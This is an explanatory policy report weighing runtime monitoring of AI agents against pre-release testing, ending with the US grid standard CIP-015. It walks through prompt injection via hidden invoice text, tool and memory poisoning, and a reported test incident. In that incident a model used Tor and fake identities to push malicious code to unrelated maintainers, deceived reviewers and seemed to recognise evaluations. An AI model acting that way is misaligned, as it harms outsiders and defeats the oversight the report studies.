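# Requiring organizations to monitor their AI agents in use: how such a rule would work and how it compares with testing before release

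## Background: AI agents and two ways to regulate them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can work toward a goal through a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can change something outside the conversation at any step. Most AI safety rules call for developers to test a model before they release it. Agents have drawn attention to another kind of rule that requires the organizations using them to monitor what they do for as long as they run.

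Agents are already common in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker's accounts department uses an agent to pay suppliers. A clerk tells it to pay last week's invoices, provided each one matches an order and is for less than €20,000. The software around the model combines the agent's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a list of available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model can only write text, so it acts by writing requests in a fixed format, called tool calls, which the software carries out. Its first tool call is to log in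 to the timber supplier's billing portal and download the open invoices. The software does this, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next request.

The agent goes through the loop perhaps six times. It downloads an invoice for €14,200 of oak, finds the matching order in the accounting system, confirms that the warehouse booked in the delivery, looks up the supplier's bank account, sends a payment order to the bank and marks the invoice as paid. The clerk has read none of these steps by the time the money has moved and the ledger has changed. The trace is the linked record of the task's instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results, in order.

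Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task runs. The same instruction may produce a different sequence the next time, and they have seen sequences from a handful of steps to thousands. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a study of 30 prominent agent products, use a similar definition with practical thresholds. A product had to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. They also left out agents built for a single trade, which makes sense for a survey, but a rule with the same exclusion would not cover the invoice agent.

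Suppose the next invoice contains a line of white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that its account details should be updated before payment. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the clerk's instruction, and may act on it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If it does act on the line, the agent changes the supplier's record and pays the invoice, both of which it has permission to do, and the money goes to a thief. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organizations worry about typically arise this way, from a sequence of steps that each look fine alone.

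A similar case appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

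### Who can see what

Four kinds of organization can each see part of the stolen payment. The provider is the company that develops and supplies a model or agent. The deployer is the organization that uses the agent in its own work and systems, here the furniture maker. A cloud host often stands between them and runs the model on its computers. The fourth kind owns a system that the agent interacts with, as the timber supplier and the bank do here.

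| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Text going into and out of the model, with the time and the account | The ledger, the bank account, and what the deployer's software does between model calls |
| Cloud host | Model calls on its own service, as far as the customer's settings allow | Systems that run elsewhere |
| Deployer | Instructions, tool calls, results, ledger and bank statement, if it keeps them | The inner workings of the model |
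| Timber supplier | A login to its portal and a download | The instruction, the model and the account behind the agent |

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, assume that a provider sees only what crosses the boundary of its own service. On that assumption, the provider would see the hidden instruction and the request to pay, but would learn of the payment only from the confirmation that the software passes back to the model. The provider's access also depends on who hosts the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from several providers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS neither stores a customer's requests and responses nor shares them with the provider. Some models require a different setting, which permits sharing.

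Hosts have their own monitoring tools. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for portable records of agent runs, the tools of Amazon, Microsoft and Google each mainly cover the models running on that company's service. A host may also scan for abuse, as AWS describes in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, but such scans look for breaches of the terms of service, and a furniture maker does not breach those terms by paying a bill.

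Only the deployer can assemble a complete record of what an agent did, and only if it has arranged to. A full trace, such as the one produced by the research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), can include the standing instructions, the complete text assembled before each model call, every tool definition and tool call, and each change to the agent's memory or to a file. Commercial products often offer far less. Based on public documentation, Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products they studied gave users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit.

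The timber supplier may not even know that its visitor was a machine. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, and 6 products presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Outsiders also can't easily trace an agent to its source. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged, according to Chocron and colleagues. But an outsider's record has the advantage of being independent of the agent. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent's own trace is unreliable because the code that misbehaves also writes the record, whereas every service the agent contacts could provide independent evidence. The bank, for example, knows which account received the money even if the agent's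 trace is wrong.

Sometimes the provider is also the deployer. This happens in internal use, which means a provider's own use of its models, including models it has not released. If the provider's accounts department ran the invoice agent, one company could see what both a provider and a deployer normally see, and a rule that takes effect at release might never apply to the model.

### Two kinds of rule, four duties

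One kind of rule requires pre-release testing, which means running trials of a model or agent before anyone puts it into use. The trials are meant to show what it can do and how it tends to behave. For the invoice agent, the provider might prepare 1,000 fake invoices with hidden instructions and count how often the agent obeys them. If it obeys twice, the furniture maker learns that the trick sometimes works on this agent, but not which of next year's invoices will contain hidden instructions.

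The other kind of rule requires runtime monitoring, which means reviewing an agent's actions as they happen, or soon after, to find harmful or unauthorized ones. A monitor, which is software and often an AI model, could read the trace and raise an alert whenever a supplier's bank details change and a payment follows in the same task. US electricity regulators already have a comparable rule, which requires grid operators to monitor the traffic inside their own networks.

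The word "monitoring" often covers four separate duties: keeping logs, reviewing them, stopping an action and reporting an incident. A company can keep logs and still fail to meet the other three duties.

Logging means recording events automatically. The furniture maker logs everything and keeps the logs for a year, so they contain the white text, the changed account number and the bank's confirmation. Logs make monitoring possible, but a company can keep them without anyone reading them, as the furniture maker does. It discovers the theft five weeks later, when the timber supplier calls to ask for its money. Reviewing logs is also harder than recording them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, from which it is difficult to extract useful information.

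By then the agent has sent three more payments to the thief. Even if a clerk had noticed on the first day, they might not have been able to stop that one task. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied, and on some enterprise platforms the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The company could have required a person to approve each payment. Kaptein and colleagues think approval is valuable but easy to overrate, because a reviewer with too many requests and too little time may approve them without checking properly, and the harmful step may be an earlier one, in this case the change of bank details.

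The furniture maker writes off the loss and tells no one. The AI agent's provider never learns that the model followed instructions written in white text in an invoice, and the thief can try the same invoice on the product's other customers.

Bills in the US Congress already treat some of these duties separately. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading AI companies to report incidents and to build the capacity to shut down or slow their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company could meet both requirements without reviewing its logs.

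### Three possible answers

The three options to weigh are a law that requires organizations to monitor their agents in use instead of testing them before release, a law that requires both, and no legal duty to do either.

The case for monitoring instead of testing starts from how agents behave. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent can take a different path each time it runs, choose its tools as it goes and sometimes write new ones, so there is no single behavior to verify before release. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that models may act differently during evaluation, and that current evaluation methods only partly capture real conditions. The provider running the tests also hasn't seen the furniture maker's supplier list or the permissions its accounts department granted. If tests reveal so little about the system that will actually run, the money might do more good if spent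 on monitoring that system. Neither Kaptein and colleagues nor the Directorate proposes abolishing testing. Moving the money from testing to monitoring is justified only if tests are nearly worthless, which is a stronger claim than that they are incomplete.

Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper on European policy for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argue for monitoring as well as testing. They call certification before market entry useful, but say it misses how an agent behaves once it meets new data, outside tools and hostile inputs. They want to add runtime monitoring, logs, incident reports and a means of suspending agents. They also think that European rules put too much weight on developers and too little on deployers, which a duty to monitor would help correct. Another reason to keep both is that a test can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt, whereas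 a monitor's alert may come after a payment has cleared and cannot recover data the agent has already sent out. Test results can also guide monitoring. For example, a furniture maker that learns its agent can be manipulated by hidden text can set the monitor to flag changes of bank details. Doing both means paying for both, and the added cost of monitoring is justified only if it catches enough of what testing misses.

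People can accept that agents can cause harm and still oppose a legal duty either to monitor them or to test them before release. They can point out that the Australian Signals Directorate itself says security tools for agents have gaps and the relevant standards are immature. A statute passed now could lock in today's methods, while guidance is easier to revise. A monitor that is itself an AI model adds to operating costs, which about 20% of respondents in the McKinsey survey said already constrained their use of AI. Monitoring also creates a store of sensitive material, since the invoice agent's traces contain suppliers' prices and perhaps the staff's messages.

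Companies may also be growing more careful without a law. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a survey by the news site VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. So large a drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, but it is consistent with companies pulling back on their own. Companies have good reason to be careful when the loss is theirs, as it is when the furniture maker pays a thief, but less reason when an agent's mistakes harm the supplier or people who never dealt with the company.

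## Judging what testing before release can establish

As of December 2026, most rules and programs that govern advanced AI depend on tests before release. They differ over who runs the tests and, even more, over what happens when a model performs poorly.

| Rule or program | Who tests | When | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | The provider, usually with outside evaluators | Before release and at intervals afterwards | The provider must add safeguards, or hold back, restrict or withdraw the model |
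| EU AI Act, conformity assessment | The provider, or an independent body for some biometric systems and regulated products | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | The system may not go on sale until it passes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with outside evaluators if it chooses | Before it releases a new or substantially modified model | Nothing automatic, but the developer must follow its own published framework |
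| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | As in California, from January 2027 | Nothing automatic |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government staff, by agreement with the developer | Often before release | Nothing automatic, but the developer or another agency may act |

The two European rows cover different things. The code's safety chapter applies to providers whose general-purpose models carry what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act requires these providers to evaluate their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show that they do. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been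 able to run its own evaluations and impose fines, but the provider still sets the limits its model must stay within.

Conformity assessment applies to finished systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. For most listed uses, the provider itself checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. Much of this has yet to take effect. TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) describes the Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems as phasing in through 2027. The furniture maker's invoice agent would probably need no assessment, because paying suppliers is not on the list.

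SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for judging catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of what their assessments found. A developer may release the model whatever the assessments found, as long as it follows its own framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false statement about risk. The RAISE Act works in much the same way. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition.

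The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, concentrates on AI abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. It has no licensing power, but a government review can still affect a release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went only to selected US organizations after such a review.

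Voluntary testing also depends on the developer's continued agreement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its newest model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defenses. Ticong notes that the institute can still find problems after a launch, but by then the safeguards have shipped.

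### How much a clean result says about rare failures

Suppose the provider of the invoice agent runs 3,000 trials and the agent passes every one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of clean trials when that number is large. If the provider's customers together run the agent a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 failures daily. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need about three million clean trials.

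Any failure during the trials raises the upper bound on the agent's true failure rate. An agent that obeys hidden instructions in 2 of 1,000 fake invoices has a measured rate of 0.2%, but the result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%.

Tests of how agents behave over long tasks usually have far fewer than 3,000 trials, because each trial can take hundreds of steps. In an AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 200 to 600 simulated tasks each to see whether they would attack outsiders to finish the job. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in 300 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate of such attempts at about 1%. That bound is too low, because the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and repeating a scenario gives less information than trying a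 new one. Counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 3%.

All of these figures hold only if the trials resemble real use, which they may not when an attacker is involved. A thief who finds wording that works on one invoice will send it to every customer of the product, and the failure rate on the provider's fake invoices is then a poor estimate of the real failure rate.

Tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If an agent fails in 1 run out of 100, 300 representative trials have a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once. A provider that skips testing leaves its customers to discover such failures.

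### The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

AISI measures how well models can hack by placing them in simulated networks and asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the models could do.

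In the worst run, Mythos 5's instructions wrongly put the intended route into the network off limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's analysis. The model tried permitted methods first and failed. After detecting that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, it planned to plant malware in a GitHub project for the machine to download. The project it chose belonged to developers unconnected to the test.

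Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and emailed the maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran other code from the model in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model responded by creating a second identity and using it to vouch for the change by email and on GitHub. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and tried to reinsert the malicious code while appearing to fix it. A maintainer refused the change. Mythos 5 was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and the run ended.

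This was the most serious of several cases. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that these actions caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The faulty instructions explain only part of this behavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

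The unsanctioned behavior began on July 25, but AISI didn't find out until the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself and concluded that one could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. It is now adding such monitoring, so one of the world's most experienced testing bodies has decided that it can't test agents safely without monitoring them.

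Anthropic's tests had not shown Mythos 5 to be unusually dangerous in this respect. In the model's safety document, Anthropic rated its behavior as roughly equal to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and better than that of most previous Claude models. Anthropic also warned in the document that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, but readers could not have learned from it that this tendency could extend to days of deceiving strangers.

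### Replaying the attack

Anthropic and AISI each investigated by restarting the model partway through the record, with simulated tools in place of the real internet. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate dropped to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. When restarted from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and edits showing that it was dealing with real developers raised that to 5%. Anthropic suspects that the model gains momentum because its notes and past actions imply that somebody has approved its course (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*).

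Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI edited the summary that a long-running agent writes when it runs out of room for the full record. They inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or making clear that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. Yet when asked directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, though the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. The model seems to have responded far more to a prohibition than to facts from which it could have inferred one.

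Mythos 5 often justified the attack by writing that the maintainer was simulated, but the grounds it gave did not prove this. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports AISI's caution that the evidence does not show whether the reasoning caused the behavior or only excused a plan already under way.

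AISI ran its 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
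| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Two models that Anthropic's release tests had rated about equal came out at 60% and 8%. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, since Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both came out at zero but gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its result might change with an easier target.

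Results also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in only one of 300 runs here. Ticong reports that in a separate Anthropic simulation, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, and both showed a large improvement. But if a law set a maximum failure rate of, say, 5%, the model would pass on one test and fail on the other.

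### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell the difference. Models were given 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the higher rating to the one from a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

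That experiment measured what a model can work out when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how often models raise the question unprompted, by searching each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models did both much more often.

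These models also behaved better. In Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognized a test, according to XenoSpectrum. More tests of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but evidence from ordinary use could, because models in ordinary use have less reason to think they are being examined. Runtime monitoring is one way to collect that evidence.

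The same doubt applies to earlier good results. AISI tested four frontier models for sabotage, one of them in a pre-release version, and found no confirmed case (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). That is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have acted the same way outside a test.

A model that identifies its surroundings as fake may also do things it would avoid in real use, so a test can overstate the danger. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. AISI therefore treats GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate with caution.

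Excusing such behavior is a problem because models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 wrote that a real maintainer was simulated and attacked that person. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. At that rate, agents doing a million tasks a day would suspect a simulation in 7,600 of them. The researchers advise evaluators to count harmful behavior as evidence even when the model writes that its situation isn't real. That seems right for a rule on testing, since a developer could otherwise explain away almost any bad result.

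### Tools, permissions and later changes

Each deployer installs a model with different tools from those its provider tested it with, which can make an agent safer in use than its test results suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately. AISI had switched such safeguards off, so its findings describe the model without them rather than the product that most customers use.

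A deployer can just as easily make an agent more dangerous. If the furniture maker connects its agent to email, for example, outsiders gain another way to send it instructions, one that the provider's tests with fake invoices did not cover.

Testing before release can also miss attacks that work through an agent's memory. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can pick up a false instruction from a document and act on it weeks later, without anything looking wrong at either point. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests for attacks that build up across sessions. One attack in the survey planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts could be wrong, but classification errors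 are less likely to explain why the survey found no such benchmark at all.

Providers replace their models every few months, and customers change their agents even more often. Both SB 53 and the EU's conformity assessment require new work after a substantial modification. These requirements cover a new version of a model, but they would probably not cover a furniture maker adding a tool to its agent or rewriting the agent's standing instructions, and they would certainly not cover an agent accumulating memories. Lawmakers could define "substantial" more broadly, but then every deployer would have to retest constantly, which starts to resemble monitoring.

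### Where testing has the advantage

The argument that testing can stop a dangerous model before anyone is exposed to it is most convincing for dangerous abilities, such as writing malware or helping to design a pathogen. A model that can do these things in a test can do them elsewhere. Recognizing the test doesn't help a model fake an ability it lacks, although the model might hide one it has. Mythos 5 was restricted to selected organizations, which shows that an assessment can limit a model's release.

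Capability tests become less useful as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety document for those models, argues that the company's assessments of advanced biological and research abilities have shifted from formal tests toward informal judgment because models keep getting top marks. If a rule made release depend on a fixed test, someone would therefore have to keep writing harder ones.

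Testing before release also fails to protect anyone if a bad result has no consequences, which is the case under SB 53 unless the developer's own framework says otherwise. It doesn't protect people from a model that the developer never releases, either. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that is for internal use only. SB 53 covers such models to a limited extent by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

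Testing before release can also expose outsiders to harm. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive encountered the model during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face was part of the same series of incidents. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests should also require containment.

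A second argument for testing before release is that it burdens few companies. SB 53's heavier duties fall on a small number of very large developers, while a duty to monitor could fall on every organization that runs an agent. The argument holds for tests of general-purpose models but is weaker for conformity assessment. That duty falls on the provider of every high-risk system, including small firms, and can pass to a deployer that substantially modifies one.

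Model tests are also cheap for society partly because one provider tests once for all its customers, without covering each customer's tools and permissions. If the furniture maker had to test its own installation, it would need thousands of trial invoices to establish what one clean test series can, and would have to start again after each change. Monitoring a few dozen payments a week might well cost it less.

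Good evidence supports the argument that monitoring comes too late. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, and noticed only because one of them had used Tor. Anthropic did worse with one of its four incidents, which took place in January 2026 and came to light in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant batch. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no further cases as serious. That finding is useful, but it came too late to help the owner of a system that an agent had entered seven months earlier.

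A monitor can stop fast-moving harm if it checks actions before they take effect. For example, it can check each payment order before the bank receives it, which delays payments, whereas a review of the logs the next morning comes after the payment has cleared. Checking early also matters because, in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 rarely turned back once its attack was under way. Recognizing a harmful action is harder than checking it in time. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

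When an action causes irreversible harm, such as emailing out a customer list, a monitor that only raises alerts acts too late. A rule would have to require a check beforehand or forbid the agent from taking the action. Testing before release helps by lowering the number of attempts, but a bound of 1 in 1,000 does little to reassure a company that a single leak would ruin.

The case for testing before release is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own machines. A law could still require an honest company to monitor an agent built on such a model, but a criminal running it at home will not comply, and neither the developer nor a cloud host can see what that copy is doing. Nobody can recall the copies, so the last opportunity to prevent this kind of misuse is before publication.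 The tests have to cover what the model can do after someone has retrained it to remove its safeguards, because a criminal can retrain it that way.

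## Learning from the electricity grid's internal monitoring rule

The closest existing model for a duty to monitor AI agents is CIP-015-1, a US standard for electric utilities. It requires the companies that run the high-voltage grid to monitor traffic between machines inside their protected networks, not only traffic that enters or leaves those networks. Engineers call this internal network security monitoring.

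The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order a new reliability standard, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which FERC has certified for the job, drafts the standards. The industry votes on the drafts. A standard becomes binding only once FERC approves it, and either FERC or NERC can then enforce it.

### An intruder who is already inside

NERC sorts the computer systems that run the grid into high, medium and low impact, according to how much harm their loss or misuse could do. The more important ones sit inside an electronic security perimeter, the logical border around a protected network. The standards in force before CIP-015-1 required utilities to monitor traffic only where it entered or left the perimeter, and only at control centers, according to FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System*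 (2022), the proposal that led to CIP-015-1. Utilities also had to look for malicious code on individual devices, but they did not have to monitor traffic between devices inside the perimeter.

The SolarWinds attack had shown why that mattered. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network monitoring product. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The updates carried a genuine SolarWinds certificate, so customers had no reason to suspect them, and defenses at the network's edge let them through. An attacker inside a utility's network could reach the software that operates circuit breakers and disconnect power plants or customers. FERC also worried about employees, because someone with administrator rights could copy data, create accounts and delete logs without anyone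 noticing.

The furniture maker's invoice agent is in much the same position as that employee. If someone hijacks the agent, a check at the network's edge detects only a valid login.

The SolarWinds attack also shows how a monitoring rule could create a security risk, because Orion, the compromised product, was itself a monitoring tool. If a law makes thousands of organizations install software that can read everything their agents do, that software becomes another trusted product worth attacking.

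### Almost seven years from proposal to first deadline

FERC published its proposal in January 2022 and received 22 sets of comments. A year later it issued Order 887, *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023), which gave NERC 15 months to write a standard with three objectives: utilities should establish a baseline of normal traffic, detect unauthorized activity, and keep logs that are good enough to investigate an attack and hard for the attacker to erase.

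NERC's drafters first tried to add the new duties to an existing standard on device security. After utilities objected, the drafters started a separate standard. Industrial Defender, a company that sells security products to utilities, counted 73 sets of responses to the new standard's first draft, from about 102 companies. The final version passed with 76.57% approval. NERC submitted it in June 2024, and FERC approved it a year later in Order 907, published as FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025).

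NERC had covered only traffic inside the perimeter, however, and FERC ordered it to add the systems that control access, even those outside the perimeter. These include the servers that check passwords, the private connections that staff use to log in remotely, and the systems that control the doors. An attacker who takes over one of them can enter the protected network as a trusted user.

NERC drafted the extension, CIP-015-2, as Project 2025-02. It was approved more easily than the original. According to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) by IESO, Ontario's grid operator, it received 87.33% approval in the ballot, and NERC's board adopted it in June 2026. FERC approved it on August 10, 2026, according to *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* by Dragos, a firm that sells grid monitoring. The two standards now share a timetable.

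| Deadline | What utilities must monitor from then on |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Traffic inside the perimeter at control centers and their backups |
| October 1, 2029 | Access-control systems for those control centers |
| October 1, 2030 | Traffic inside the perimeter at other medium-impact sites with outside connections, such as substations and power plants |
| October 1, 2031 | Access-control systems for those other sites |

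NERC's *Implementation Plan* explains that the wait is long because few vendors sell the equipment, some sites must shut down machinery to install it, and utilities need time to learn to analyze the data. Control centers come first because a failure there would do the most damage.

Full coverage will therefore arrive almost 11 years after FireEye's discovery. If a rule for agents were proposed today and moved at the same speed, its first deadline would fall in 2033, by which time providers would have replaced their current models many times. Such a rule should be able to move faster, because much of the grid's delay comes from installing hardware in working substations, whereas an agent's actions already pass through software.

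The timetable also means that nobody knows yet how well CIP-015-1 works. FERC's case for it rests on past attacks and on exercises. In one exercise, a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into an organization's network and went unnoticed, partly because the organization did too little monitoring. This is decent evidence that unmonitored networks are dangerous, but it doesn't show that legally requiring monitoring leads to monitoring that catches intruders.

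### What the three requirements demand

NERC's *CIP-015-1* is nine pages long, and much of that defines who must comply. It contains three requirements, numbered R1 to R3.

R1, the monitoring duty, has three parts. A utility must choose data feeds "using a risk-based rationale", use them to detect anomalous activity, and evaluate what it detects to decide on further action. R2 requires the utility to retain data associated with any activity it has judged anomalous, at least until it has finished acting on that activity. R3 requires it to protect the monitoring data against unauthorized deletion or modification.

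Most of the detail is in a non-binding companion document, NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025). It describes a data feed as a place to collect traffic combined with a way of collecting it. The usual method is to configure a switch, the device that passes messages between machines, to send a copy of all traffic to a separate collector, which doesn't disrupt the machines.

The document gives the example of an imaginary control center with one core switch and several smaller ones. The utility collects data at the core switch because nearly all traffic crosses it. It also collects at the switch connecting the main servers, which often exchange traffic that bypasses the core. It adds the switch serving the machine used for remote logins because an attacker would probably try that machine first. It leaves out the operators' workstations, which rarely contact one another and already keep detailed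 logs, and backups, which generate heavy traffic of almost no interest to a security analyst.

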